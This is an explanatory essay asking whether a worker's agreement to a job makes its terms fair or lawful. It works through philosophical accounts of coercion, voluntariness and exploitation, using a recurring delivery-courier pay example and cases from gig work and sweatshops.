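# Does agreeing to a job make its terms fair or lawful? Consent, exploitation and the option to leave

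## What does it mean to say that a worker chose the job?

Consent is agreement to terms, and workers give it when they accept a job with certain pay, hours and rules. Employers, online platforms and some economists cite this consent to defend jobs that critics call underpaid, dangerous or insecure, saying that the workers chose these jobs and can leave them.

Doubts about this kind of defence are old. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas worried that people who borrowed at interest out of need did not agree entirely freely. Karl Marx argued that workers who own no means of production must sell their labour or starve, so their choice of employer is not truly voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses both views.

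A recent version of the defence comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2024, Uber and its rival Lyft settled a lawsuit with the Massachusetts attorney general over whether their drivers were employees. Uber's chief legal officer, Tony West, then published a letter supporting rules under which people "can choose work that fits the rhythms of their lives". Weil (2026), the state's lead expert witness in the case, attacks the letter in *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility*. Weil accepts that people like control over their hours, but thinks companies have used this preference to build a myth that now threatens workers' legal protections.

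### The jobs in dispute

Precarious work is uncertain in its duration, income or legal status, and often comes with low pay, little social protection and real obstacles to joining a union. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, describes it as a means for employers to shift risks and responsibilities onto workers, according to OSHwiki, a European reference site on workplace safety. Precarious work is not new. In *Gig Work, Planning Agency, and the Relevance of Outside Options*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Friedemann Bieber mentions the dockworkers whom nineteenth-century employers hired by the day.

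Platform work is paid work that a company organises through an app or website, using automated systems to make decisions. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers both employees and the self-employed, whether they work online or in a particular place. The World Bank estimates that up to 435 million people earn income this way, according to JURIST's *Rights group urges binding gig worker protections in ILO platform labor treaty* (2026).

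Algorithmic management is the use of software, sometimes including AI, to do work that human managers used to do, such as assigning tasks, setting pay, and tracking, rating and disciplining workers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers and found at least one such tool in 90% of firms in the United States, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Its definition includes software that only records working time, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people have software in place of a human boss.

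A salaried nurse may have a very secure job even though an algorithm sets her shifts. A fruit picker may have a very insecure job that involves no app. Meal couriers often work under all three conditions.

### The defence in five steps

Written out as an argument, the defence looks like this:

1. The worker knew the terms when she took the job.
2. Nobody forced her to take it.
3. She took it because she expected to be better off with it than without it.
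4. She may leave.
5. Therefore the terms are acceptable.

A worker's knowledge of the terms and her freedom from force matter when she agrees to the job. The gain she expects comes over the life of the job, and her freedom to leave matters every day once she has started. She can have one of these without the others. She may have understood every clause of a contract that she now cannot afford to leave, or be free to quit a job whose pay the recruiter lied about.

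Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the premise that any terms a person accepts knowingly, freely and for her own benefit are acceptable. People who use the defence seldom state this premise, but most of the disagreement is about it.

In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2007) gives a more careful version of the defence. He writes about factories with low wages and harsh conditions, mostly in poor countries, and argues that, other things being equal, it is wrong to take the option of sweatshop work away from people who would choose it. His first reason is autonomy. People take these jobs to survive, support a family or pay for a child's schooling, and he thinks others should respect decisions so central to a person's life even when they think the decision is bad. His second reason is that a worker's choice is evidence of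 what she prefers. If she picks the factory from a few bad options, she probably prefers it to the others, so anyone who removes it will probably harm her.

That conclusion is much narrower than step 5. It concerns governments, boycotters and other third parties, and Zwolinski expressly declines to infer that the employer treats the workers permissibly, let alone well. The conclusion could still permit some interference, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to interfere. Kates (2015), in *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Limits of Choice*, describes what he calls the "Choice Argument" in the same way.

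### A courier's choice in numbers

The claim that a worker gains from a job has a fairly exact meaning, and a simple example brings it out. A delivery firm offers a courier a job. Her work is worth 20 an hour to the firm, and the best she can do elsewhere is worth 10 an hour to her. (The currency does not matter.)

That 10 is her outside option, the best alternative she has if she refuses or leaves the job. Her reservation wage is the lowest pay at which she would take this particular job. Here it is also 10, because the two jobs in the example are equally tiring, risky and convenient. If riding cost her 2 an hour in repairs that she wouldn't have to pay for in the other job, her reservation wage would be 12. If she would give up 1 an hour to choose her own hours, it would be 9. Flexibility can therefore benefit a worker and also allow a firm to hire her for less.

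With a reservation wage of 10, any pay between 10 and 20 leaves both sides better off than no deal. The surplus is the total gain from the job, the value of the work minus the reservation wage:

surplus = 20 − 10 = 10

Pay divides this surplus without changing its size. If the courier is paid 11, the courier gains 1 and the firm gains 9. If the pay is 19, the courier gains 9 and the firm gains 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harsher example, in which an employer gets $10 an hour of value from a worker who needs $2 to subsist and has no other options. The employer pays $3, so the worker gets $1 of the $8 surplus.

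The courier's alternative could change while the job stays the same. It might fall to 6 if a local warehouse closes, or rise to 14 if a new one opens.

| Her best alternative | Pay that benefits both | Surplus | Her gain at pay of 11 | The firm's gain at pay of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | between 6 and 20 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | between 10 and 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 14 | between 14 and 20 | 6 | she refuses | none |

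When the alternative falls to 6, the firm can offer 7 and she will still accept. When it rises to 14, the firm must pay more than 14 or lose her. Oddly, the fourth column shows that at the same pay of 11, her gain from the job is five times as large after the warehouse closes as before, though she earns no more and is in a weaker position. A large gain may mean that the job is good or that her alternatives are bad, and an observer cannot tell which from the size of the gain alone.

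Two people can also face the same terms but have different alternatives. Bieber, on the Blog of the APA, compares a student who drives for a ride-hailing app to save for an expensive holiday with a single parent who drives to pay for rent, food and basic healthcare. The student can wait for the well-paid hours, while the parent may feel compelled to take whatever rides come up, including badly paid ones.

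An outside option helps a worker only if she can take it. Her exit option is her practical and legal ability to leave a job without losing more than she can bear. Suppose the courier joined at 12 an hour under a contract with a fee for quitting, which comes to 3 an hour when spread over the hours she expects to work elsewhere. The other job still pays 10, but moving to it is now worth only 7 to her. The firm can cut her pay to 8 and she will stay, although she would not have joined at 8. Her staying therefore doesn't show that the job is better for her than one paying 10 an hour.

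### Four questions in the word "acceptable"

This arithmetic does not show whether pay of 11 is acceptable. People who ask whether it is may be asking any of four questions.

- Is the agreement valid? Valid consent changes what people may do to one another. As Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, puts the standard view, an act that was impermissible before a person consented to it becomes permissible afterwards. If the courier's consent is valid, the firm may send her across the city in the rain, which it had no business doing the day before.
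- Are the terms fair? This is about what each side gives and gets, and perhaps about how they came to agree on it.
- Does the employer act wrongly in offering these terms, or in holding the worker to them?
- May the state forbid the deal, or refuse to enforce it?

Whether a worker's agreement is valid, whether the terms are fair, whether the employer acts wrongly and whether the state should intervene are separate questions, and the answer to one does not always settle the others. They are easy to mistake for a single question because in simple cases the answers go together. If a gang forces a man to work by threatening his family, his agreement is void, the terms are unfair, the gang acts wrongly and the police should stop it.

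A choice can fail to excuse the person who extracted it and still give everyone else a reason not to obstruct it. Zwolinski uses the example of a mugging for a related purpose. A victim's "agreement" to hand over his wallet at gunpoint gives the mugger no right to the money, and the mugger plainly acts wrongly. But a passer-by who held the victim's arm to stop him handing it over, believing death is better than dishonour, would also wrong the victim.

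Terms can also be unfair without the employer being to blame. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that unfair deals are very common but that the parties usually cannot tell which of them is getting too much. When they cannot tell, it is hard to blame either. This might be true of a delivery firm that posts one rate for everybody and knows nothing of any courier's alternatives. It is harder to excuse a firm that has worked out what each courier would settle for.

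Showing that an employer acts wrongly does not show that the state should step in. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer wrote a standard book on exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone, which many philosophers think is possible even when both sides gain). He called the seriousness of the wrong its "moral weight" and the reasons it gives people to act, including reasons for outsiders to intervene, its "moral force". Suppose that the state bans courier pay below 12. If the firm then pays 12, the courier who was on 11 gains. If it cancels the job, she is back at 10. Someone certain that the firm wronged her at 11 could still need to know which response is more likely before deciding whether to support the ban.

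The state may also have a reason to forbid a deal that wrongs neither party. A courier and a firm might both be happy with sixteen-hour shifts at 19 an hour, but an exhausted courier endangers pedestrians.

In the five-step defence, what the courier knew and whether anyone forced her bear mainly on validity. Her expected gain is a reason for outsiders to hesitate before they take the job away. None of the four premises concerns how the two sides split the surplus, so all four can be true whether the pay is 10.50 or 19.50. Anyone who uses them to show that the terms are fair must therefore hold that every rate in between is fair too. Some people do hold that, because they think free and informed agreement is all that fairness in a bargain requires. Others think the split matters in its own right.

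### Lawful and unfair, unlawful and welcome

Whether the law permits a job is relevant only to the question about the state, and even there, current law may differ from what the law should be.

Suppose the courier's country has a minimum wage of 12 that covers only employees, and she is genuinely self-employed. Paying her 11 is lawful, but the firm keeps nine tenths of the surplus and she gets less than the legal minimum for an employee making the same deliveries. Many people would call that unfair. The ILO convention allows this result, because it requires ratifying governments to secure the minimum wage for platform workers in an employment relationship, but only to "give consideration" to doing so for other platform workers.

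In practice, it is often disputed whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023 and calculated median pay of $5.12 an hour, nearly 30% below the federal minimum wage. The sample was not representative, and the calculation subtracts both the workers' expenses and the value of benefits that employees normally receive, so the figure is lower than what they took home. If these workers are independent contractors, minimum-wage law does not protect them and pay at that level can be lawful. Human Rights Watch argues in *US major companies violate gig workers rights* (2025) that companies misclassify them, labelling them self-employed when the facts of the work make them employees.

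A worker might gladly take an unlawful job. The online essay *If all trade is voluntary, then what is “exploitation?”* describes a factory that pays $5 an hour for dangerous indoor work in a region where most other jobs are farm labour in the hot sun at $2. The owners could cut the risk of injury by 10% by installing $1,000 worth of equipment, but they don't. If we add a law requiring the equipment, the job becomes illegal as it stands, but a farm labourer who understands the danger may still want it badly because it more than doubles her pay. Her willingness does not make the factory lawful, because safety rules of this kind are usually non-waivable, meaning that a worker keeps the protection even if she agrees to give it up.

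Something similar happens in real life. Zwolinski notes that many developing countries have labour laws that officials enforce poorly or ignore, sometimes deliberately, because they fear that multinational companies will go elsewhere. Zwolinski also describes workers' "eager readiness" to take jobs in such factories. That eagerness is some evidence of what the workers' other options are like, but it is not evidence that the owners could not have afforded the $1,000.

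## Is a choice voluntary when the alternatives are bad?

A worker may be eager for a job only because her other options are worse. Her choice is still voluntary in the weakest sense, since she picked the job from the options she had, but that sense is too broad to be useful. A commentary on the political economist Michael Munger, published by Liberty Fund (2015), applies it to someone who must often choose between performing sexual services and taking a beating. If she performs the services, her choice is "voluntary given the set of alternatives", and by definition she is better off for making it. People who say that nobody forced a worker to take a job must have a stronger sense of "voluntary" in mind.

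### Threats, offers and baselines

When people say a worker took a job voluntarily, they usually mean that nobody threatened her. Coercion is getting someone to agree by threatening to make her worse off than she is entitled to be. A threat leaves a person worse off if she refuses, and an offer leaves her better off if she accepts. Both comparisons need a baseline to measure from. In a 1969 essay, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick used both what would happen in the normal course of events and what morality requires.

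Suppose a hotel offers a cleaner 250 a week for the summer, when she would otherwise earn 200 a week from odd jobs. If she refuses, she will still have the 200 she would have had if the hotel had never called, so the proposal is an offer on the normal baseline. It is also an offer on the moral baseline, as long as the hotel owes her nothing.

Now suppose that 100 of the 250 is pay the hotel still owes her for last summer's work, and that it will pay this debt only if she comes back. The new work therefore pays just 150, and she would turn it down if she already had the money she is owed. She stopped expecting that money long ago, so in the normal course of events she would have 200, and the proposal still looks like an offer. But if the hotel paid the debt, as it ought to, she would have 300 without coming back. Refusing leaves her 100 short of that, so on the moral baseline the same proposal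 is a threat.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses two of Nozick's cases. In the first, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. This is an offer on the normal baseline and a threat on the moral one. In the second, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 starts to demand an unpleasant task as well. This is a threat on the normal baseline, but not on the moral one if the dealer ought to supply no drugs. For Nozick, the baseline that counts is the one the person prefers. The slave prefers what morality requires and the addict prefers what usually happens, so both proposals are threats. By that rule, the hotel is threatening the cleaner, because she would rather have her 300.

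The normal baseline can give odd results. If the hotel had paid 300 for years and then cut the rate to 250, "take it or leave" would count as a threat, and so would any shop's price rise. Zimmerman, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, answers that a customer who can get a better price elsewhere faces only an unattractive proposal. The loss must also be large enough to coerce, which rules out "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together." Zimmerman is unsure about someone who demands $199 not to throw ink on a $200 blazer.

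### Nozick and Olsaretti on working or starving

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers a worker, Z, who must work or starve. Other people, A through Y, have made choices that leave Z no other option. Some of them own the businesses and some took the better jobs. Nozick holds that Z still works voluntarily if they all acted voluntarily and within their rights.

When one applicant takes the last good job in town, the next has fewer options, but it would be strange to say that the first applicant forced her into anything.

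One problem with Nozick's test is that it makes the voluntariness of a choice depend on whether other people acted within their rights. Two women in different towns might take the same bad job because the only other factory nearby has closed. In one town the owner retired, and in the other a competitor burned the factory down. The women face the same options and choose for the same reasons, yet on Nozick's test the first chooses voluntarily and the second does not. A follower of Nozick could reply that this is the right result, because consent is about how people treat one another and only the second woman has suffered a wrong.

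Nozick's test also makes the appeal to choice less useful to people who defend hard jobs. Before they can call the worker's choice voluntary, they have to show that the owners had a right to what they own and to use it as they did, and that is most of what is in dispute. Zimmerman makes this point about coercion, and Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that libertarian defences of unrestrained markets rest on a moralised definition of voluntariness.

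Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. A violinist who has no other way to earn a living, but who would join the orchestra even if she won the lottery, joins it voluntarily, since that lack is not why she joins. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti judges whether an alternative is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being. By a subjective standard, an executive who could not bear to fly economy might count as forced to keep his job, while a labourer who had learned to expect very little would count as free.

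By this standard Z does not work voluntarily, whatever rights A through Y had. Olsaretti thinks this matters because others may hold a person responsible for the consequences of her choice only if the choice was voluntary. If a warehouse worker with no acceptable alternative injures her back, her employer cannot say that she should bear the cost of the injury simply because she took the job.

### Employers who keep the alternatives away

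Zimmerman wants an account of coercion that does not depend on prior rights. He accepts that most wage proposals, even very bad ones, are real offers, because a worker facing hunger wants to receive them. But he thinks some offers are coercive.

Zimmerman imagines that a factory owner kidnaps a man and leaves him on the beach of an island where the jobs are much worse than on the mainland. The next day the owner offers him one of these jobs, which will save him from starving. Another factory owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches the man before the kidnapper does and makes the same offer. Zimmerman grants that both owners exploit the man's misfortune, but he argues that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper took away his better options.

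Zimmerman concludes from cases like this that a wage offer is coercive if and only if workers would strongly prefer another starting position that is technologically and economically feasible, and capitalists prevent them from having it. In eighteenth-century Europe, for example, wage offers were coercive if village life was still viable and better than the mills, and capitalists stopped workers from going back to it. Employers might also keep workers from a better starting position by breaking unions.

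Some cases are harder to classify. Workers and their supporters in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steel mill that its owner was closing. A study found that the plan was essentially viable, but nobody would lend them the money. Zimmerman does not decide whether the lenders kept the workers from having an alternative or merely failed to help. If they only failed to help, he says, the wage offers that remained were at most exploitative.

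Competition is also a problem for the account. If a hundred firms offer the same wage, removing one changes nothing for the worker, so no single firm's offer makes her worse off. Zimmerman can call such offers coercive only by comparing them with a world in which no firm made them, and he does not claim to know what that world would be like.

An encyclopedia entry also called *Coercive Wage Offers* summarises a different objection, which Lawrence Alexander raised in 1983. On Zimmerman's account, nearly every wage offer would be coercive, because workers would presumably prefer to be given all the capital, and capitalists prevent this by keeping what they own. Zimmerman could answer that refusing to make a gift is only a failure to help. This answer is weaker if the workers start running the factory themselves and the owner calls the police to stop them.

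### Property law and the working class as a whole

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American legal scholar Robert Hale considers a man who owns nothing and refuses to work for anyone. Although no law forbids him to eat, property law forbids him to eat any food without its owner's consent. He also needs permission to grow food or make goods for sale, because in every settled country the land and machinery have owners too. Unless some owner relents, he must work for an employer or starve, and Hale concludes that the law puts him in this position.

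Hale uses "coercion" much more broadly than most writers. In his sense, property law coerces a shopper into paying five cents for a bag of peanuts. Workers also coerce employers, because part of their pay comes from the employer's fear that they will leave. Hale adds that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it".

Hale's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the state exerts no pressure in a private wage bargain, but it doesn't show that the bargain is bad. Bleeding Heart Libertarian's *Are Markets Coercive?* notes that progressive legal scholars and some conservatives now quote Hale as an indictment of capitalism, but his argument alone cannot support one. If the starving labourer and the peanut buyer are both coerced, a critic needs another way to tell them apart, such as how badly off each would be after refusing.

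The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether workers have to sell their labour at all, and answered that each of them may be free not to, even though all of them together are not. Suppose a town has 1,000 wage workers and enough trade for 50 of them to open shops, but only 30 are trying. Any one of the others could still open a shop, because there is room for 20 more, but there isn't room for all 1,000 to do so. Ehring, in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, distinguishes the distributive sense of the claim that workers must sell their labour, which concerns each worker, from the collective sense, which concerns all of them together. After the philosopher George Brenkert challenged Cohen's view that individual workers may be free, Cohen (1985), in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, defended it on the ground that there are more ways out of wage labour than workers trying to use them.

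An employer could therefore truthfully tell each worker in the town that she could leave wage work, even though they could not all leave. This does not invalidate any one worker's agreement, since on Cohen's account she did have a way out. Collective unfreedom also may not always be bad. Only one violinist can lead an orchestra, and the others have no grounds for complaint. The workers' collective unfreedom is more serious because being able to live without an employer matters more to most people than leading an orchestra.

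### Munger's "euvoluntary" exchange

Munger, who generally favours markets, coined the word "euvoluntary" for an exchange that is truly voluntary. In an article for AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, he gives six conditions:

1. Each side owns what it is trading.
2. Each side is able to transfer it, and they actually agree to do so.
3. Neither side regrets the exchange afterwards, because each gets at least the value it expected.
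4. The exchange does not impose large or dangerous costs on other people without their consent.
5. Neither side forces the other to trade by threatening it.
6. Neither side would suffer harm from failing to trade, as in "If I don't trade I will starve!"

A job can fail the third condition if the recruiter lied about the hours. The sixth is the controversial one, especially among Munger's allies, because it counts a person as coerced by her circumstances even when nobody has threatened her. In *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, Guzmán and Munger (2019) refine it so that an exchange stops being euvoluntary when the weaker side is in dire need and the stronger side also has a vastly better outside option. Two destitute neighbours who trade food for firewood can therefore trade euvoluntarily.

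Munger does not want the state to stop every exchange that fails the test. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2013) he calls his conditions sufficient, so an exchange that fails them may still be just. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Sandel, in which a peasant sells a cornea to feed his starving family. Munger agrees that the sale is not truly voluntary, but argues that the peasant would not be grateful if someone sent soldiers to prevent it.

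Guzmán and Munger limit what the stronger side may demand by requiring it to bargain as if the weaker side's outside option were better than it is, unless this would mean trading at a loss. How much better depends on how much disparity an observer will tolerate, which they leave open. A radical egalitarian could tolerate none and find almost every bargain unfair, while a radical libertarian could tolerate so much that no bargain would count as unfair.

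### The patient with no other option

A surgeon tells a patient that he will die within a day unless she operates. The patient has no acceptable alternative, but hardly anyone thinks this prevents him from consenting. Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, treats the case as a decisive counterexample to the idea that a lack of acceptable alternatives is enough to undermine consent. Guzmán and Munger quote a similar eighteenth-century example from David Hume. Hume thought that a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon money must pay it, although his situation is not so different from that of a man who promises money to a robber.

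The objection succeeds against the claim that a worker's agreement is void simply because she had nowhere else to go. But the patient's consent only gives the surgeon permission to operate. If the surgeon charges him his life savings for a routine procedure, he can be glad he agreed and still have a grievance about the price. Wilkinson makes a similar point about a nurse in a town with one hospital. If she takes the job willingly and knows what it involves, her consent is valid, but the hospital could still be treating her unfairly by underpaying her.

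Zimmerman can accept this reply. The surgeon did not cause the illness, so she does not coerce the patient, though her terms may exploit him. Zimmerman thinks that if a passer-by will save a drowning man only in return for his life savings, the terms are so exploitative that the promise to pay is probably void. That would cancel the debt without making the rescue wrong. Guzmán and Munger can accept the reply too. On their view, the operation is not euvoluntary if the surgeon can easily do without the fee, but it is permissible, and she must not use the patient's desperation to raise the price. Hale would have to judge the fee on grounds other than coercion, as he recommends.

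The surgery case is more awkward for Olsaretti. The patient agrees because he has no acceptable alternative, so on her definition his choice is not voluntary. If valid consent required voluntary choice in this sense, the surgeon would have no permission to operate. But Olsaretti's condition is about responsibility for costs, so she can say that the patient's consent permits the operation without making him responsible for whatever the surgeon decides to charge.

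Nozick has the opposite problem. He can count the patient's consent as voluntary, because illness violates nobody's rights. But he holds that people are entitled to what they gain through voluntary exchange of things they rightfully own, so he can call the surgeon greedy but not unjust as long as she stays within her rights.

Wilkinson adds the exception that a lack of options can invalidate consent when someone else has wrongfully caused it. If an assailant threatens to kill a man unless he donates a kidney to the assailant's sister, his consent is defective even if the surgeon knows nothing about the threat. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* makes a similar distinction, arguing that desperate circumstances cannot wrongfully coerce anyone because only people and organisations have moral duties to breach.

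Wilkinson suggests that the consent of poor women in India who carry pregnancies for foreign couples may be defective if their government knowingly leaves them facing destitution when it has a duty to help. The same could be true of the hotel cleaner. Suppose the hotel owes her nothing, but the government withholds a benefit of 300 a week that it owes her. Her agreement to work for 250 is then suspect, even though the hotel has threatened nobody. Her agreement to any other job she took only to escape that poverty would be suspect too. Since this would apply to almost any work she could find, it is not a reason to single out the hotel. A critic who wants to do that has to look at what the hotel pays her and how it treats her.

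## Can a job that benefits a willing worker still exploit her?

Critics who accept that a worker agreed to her job may still say that her employer exploits her, meaning that it takes unfair advantage of her. Most philosophers define exploitation roughly this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about what makes an advantage unfair. A chess player who attacks a weakness in his opponent's defence takes advantage of it without wronging anyone. An exploiter must also gain something from the other person. A firm that refuses to hire a woman because of her race discriminates against her but doesn't exploit her, because it gains nothing from her.

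A person can benefit from a deal that exploits her. Suppose a man sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in a desert. She is better off than if he had walked past, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. A critic who calls the sale exploitative because the price is unfair needs some idea of what a fair price would be.

*What exploitation is* (Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people on how they apply the word. According to Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, people on the left and right largely agree that exploitation is the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. That definition doesn't specify which uses of power are unjust.

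In the earlier example, the courier's work is worth 20 an hour to the delivery firm, her best alternative is worth 10 to her, and the firm pays her 11. She gains 1 an hour by taking the job, and the firm gains 9.

### Splitting the gain

The desert hiker is a problem for the idea that a fair wage splits the surplus equally, which would make it 15 here. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus even when she pays $1,000 for the water, so by this rule she would be exploiting the seller.

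The mathematician John Nash proposed a more general rule for bargains. It picks the price at which the two sides' gains, multiplied together, are largest. If money matters equally to the courier and the firm at every level of pay, the quantity to maximise at a wage *w* is:

(*w* − 10) × (20 − *w*)

At pay of 11, the product is 1 × 9 = 9, and it peaks at pay of 15, where it is 5 × 5 = 25. But if the courier's alternative falls to 6 because a warehouse has closed, the peak moves down to 13. Her fair wage would then be 2 lower for the same work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about a traveller who must sell her phone cheaply because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. Nash's rule takes her position without a deal as given, even though it results from a crime.

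### The going rate

An older tradition bases the fair price on the market. Aquinas seems to have thought that the just price was the prevailing one, and that a seller who used fraud or a temporary monopoly to charge more acted unjustly.

John Locke defended a similar view in a short work from 1695, *Venditio*. He imagined a merchant sending one shipload of corn to Dunkirk, which is close to famine, and another to Ostend, where conditions are normal. Locke thought the merchant could justly charge more in Dunkirk, as long as the buyers could afford it. If he charged less, speculators would probably buy the corn and resell it at the higher price. Merchants who could not charge high prices in good markets would also be unable to cover their losses in bad ones, and would soon stop trading. But Locke thought it unjust for a merchant to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an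 anchor that usually sells for 100, because he knows the captain has to pay.

By Locke's standard, paying a courier 11 is fair if that is the going rate for couriers in the town, even if the rate is low because many people need work. It is unfair if other couriers get 14 and the firm offers her 11 because it knows her rent is due.

Many libertarians go further and maintain that a voluntary exchange cannot be exploitative at all, as Steiner reports in *Exploitation takes time*. One argument for this starts from the idea that goods and labour have no correct value apart from what people would give for them. The courier prefers 11 to an hour of her time, and the firm prefers the hour to 11, so both gain. But Locke's captain also prefers an overpriced anchor to a shipwreck, and Locke still thought the price unjust.

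The going rate may itself result from a monopoly or from workers' ignorance. Alan Wertheimer therefore held that the fair price is the one that would emerge in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Suppose several firms could each get 20 an hour from the courier's work. In such a market they would bid against one another until her pay was close to 20, so the firm that pays her 11 exploits her. But if so many people wanted the work that competing firms would keep hiring until one more courier was worth only 11 an hour to them, 11 would be the fair price. Wertheimer accepted that a price could be non-exploitative in this sense and still not be just, all things considered.

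The main difficulty is deciding which kinds of pressure count toward exploitation. A woman who has left her lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich, and few people would think the seller wrongs her. If someone had stolen her lunch, or she were starving, a high price would look worse. A follower of Wertheimer seems to need a prior theory of justice to separate these cases.

The economists A. C. Pigou and Joan Robinson earlier used a more mechanical definition, under which an employer exploits workers if it pays them less than one more worker would add to its output. If one more courier would add 20, pay of 11 and pay of 19 are both exploitative. The fair wage for the same deliveries would also usually rise when a colleague quit, because each extra worker usually adds less than the one before.

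### Marx and the unpaid hours

Marx held that capitalists buy workers' labour power, their capacity to work, for less than the value of what the workers produce. *Exploitation: A primer* (Vrousalis, 2018) gives the example of a worker whose wage is worth six hours of labour but whose contract requires twelve. She works six hours for her own keep and the other six for the capitalist without pay. Marx called what she produces in those unpaid hours surplus value. He defined the rate of exploitation as surplus value divided by the value of the labour power, which here is 6 ÷ 6, or 100%.

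Marx measured value in labour time, but we can roughly apply his measure to the courier using money. Her rate of exploitation is 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%. In an eight-hour shift, she covers her own pay in 4.4 hours and works the other 3.6 for the firm. If she were paid 19, the rate would drop to about 5%, but the firm would still exploit her in Marx's sense.

Marx relied on the labour theory of value, which holds that the value of a good depends on the labour needed to make it. Economists have largely abandoned this theory since the 1870s. An hour of surgery and an hour of sweeping have no obvious common unit, and land has value though nobody made it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that one could build a formally identical theory with corn, instead of labour, as the source of all value. Marx's formulas also seem to imply that industries with many workers and few machines earn higher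 rates of profit, which is false. He tried to fix this problem in the third volume of *Capital*, and scholars still dispute whether he succeeded.

G. A. Cohen thought Marx's charge of exploitation could survive without the labour theory of value. Even if workers do not create value, he argued, they create the products that have value, and the capitalist takes part of what those products are worth. Wood (1995) defends the charge differently in *Exploitation*. On Wood's reading, Marx already had good grounds for thinking that capitalists exploit workers, and used the rate of surplus value only to measure that exploitation.

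Other objections do not depend on the theory of value. A state that taxes healthy workers to support disabled people forces the workers to hand over part of what they produce, but hardly anyone thinks the disabled people exploit the workers. And a worker whose government would support her if she quit is not forced to work, but her employer could still underpay her.

### Unequal property and past wrongs

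The economist John Roemer thought Marxists should look at who owns what, and paid less attention to what happens in the workplace. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, sets out Roemer's test. Capitalists exploit workers if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The workers would be better off if they left society with their own skills and an equal share per head of its property.
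2. The capitalists would be worse off if they left on the same terms.
3. The capitalists would be worse off if the workers left with only what they own now.

In one of Roemer's examples, Robinson has plenty of capital and Friday has little, and neither employs the other. On their own, Robinson would work eight hours a day to meet his needs and Friday would work sixteen. When they trade goods, Robinson works four hours and Friday works twelve. Both save four hours, but Roemer thinks Robinson exploits Friday, who would not have to work for Robinson's benefit if they had equal shares of the capital.

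This test compares the courier's 11 with what couriers could earn if they had an equal share of society's property. If they could earn 16, capitalists as a class exploit them whether they earn 11 or 15. The test does not show that her firm treats her worse than any other firm would.

Hillel Steiner, a libertarian, argues that a voluntary exchange can be exploitative. On his account, one party exploits another if it gains more from the deal, and the other gains less, than they would have if nobody's rights had been violated beforehand. *The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson 2013) illustrates this with a car auction in which one bidder would pay up to $1,000 and another up to $800. A thief steals the first bidder's wallet, so the car goes to the second for $600. Without the theft, it would have sold for at least $810. On Steiner's account, the buyer exploits the seller, even though the thief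 robbed someone else.

Suppose a rival firm would have paid the courier 15, but an arsonist burned down its depot. On Steiner's account, her present firm then exploits her by paying her 11, even if it had nothing to do with the fire. If the rival instead closed because its owner retired, and no other injustice lowered her pay, paying her 11 is not exploitative, even if 11 buys very little.

Zwolinski argues that if a company violates nobody's rights by giving the foreign poor nothing, it violates nobody's rights by giving them a badly paid sweatshop job. Ferguson responds on Steiner's behalf with the example of a woman who would normally want $10,000 for a family heirloom, but sells it for $100 because she needs money after an arsonist destroys her home. She gains from the sale, but she was entitled to bargain from a better position. The same could be true of sweatshop workers if past violations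 of their rights have left them poor.

How often this kind of exploitation happens depends on what rights people have. Nozick thought that people could take unowned land and resources as long as they did not make others worse off. Steiner thinks that people who take these things owe everyone else their full market value, and he applies this even to inherited genetic advantages. He would therefore find exploitation in many jobs that would not be exploitative under Nozick's principles.

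Roemer and Steiner face the same well-known difficulty. In a case that Vrousalis uses, a man is stuck in a pit, and a passer-by who could easily pull him out will do so only if he pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. The passer-by seems to exploit him even if everyone started with equal property and the man fell in after turning down cheap insurance. Zwolinski gives the opposite case, in which a builder charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack. The builder profits from an injustice but does not seem to exploit the owner.

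A defender of these accounts could say that justice requires people to help each other out of danger, whatever caused it. A man who jumped into the pit on purpose is a harder case. If rescuers must always help for a low price, people have less reason to avoid foolish risks, so some philosophers would let the rescuer profit. Others would cap the profit, which seems more reasonable, but then something other than past injustice has to set the cap.

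### Respect, need and power

Ruth Sample holds that to exploit someone is to seek an advantage from her in a way that fails to respect her value as a person. An employer can do this by profiting from a worker without making sure the job meets her basic needs, or by profiting from an injustice she has suffered. If a full week's work at 11 does not cover the courier's food, rent and healthcare, the firm exploits her. If it does cover them and no past injustice is involved, the firm probably does not exploit her.

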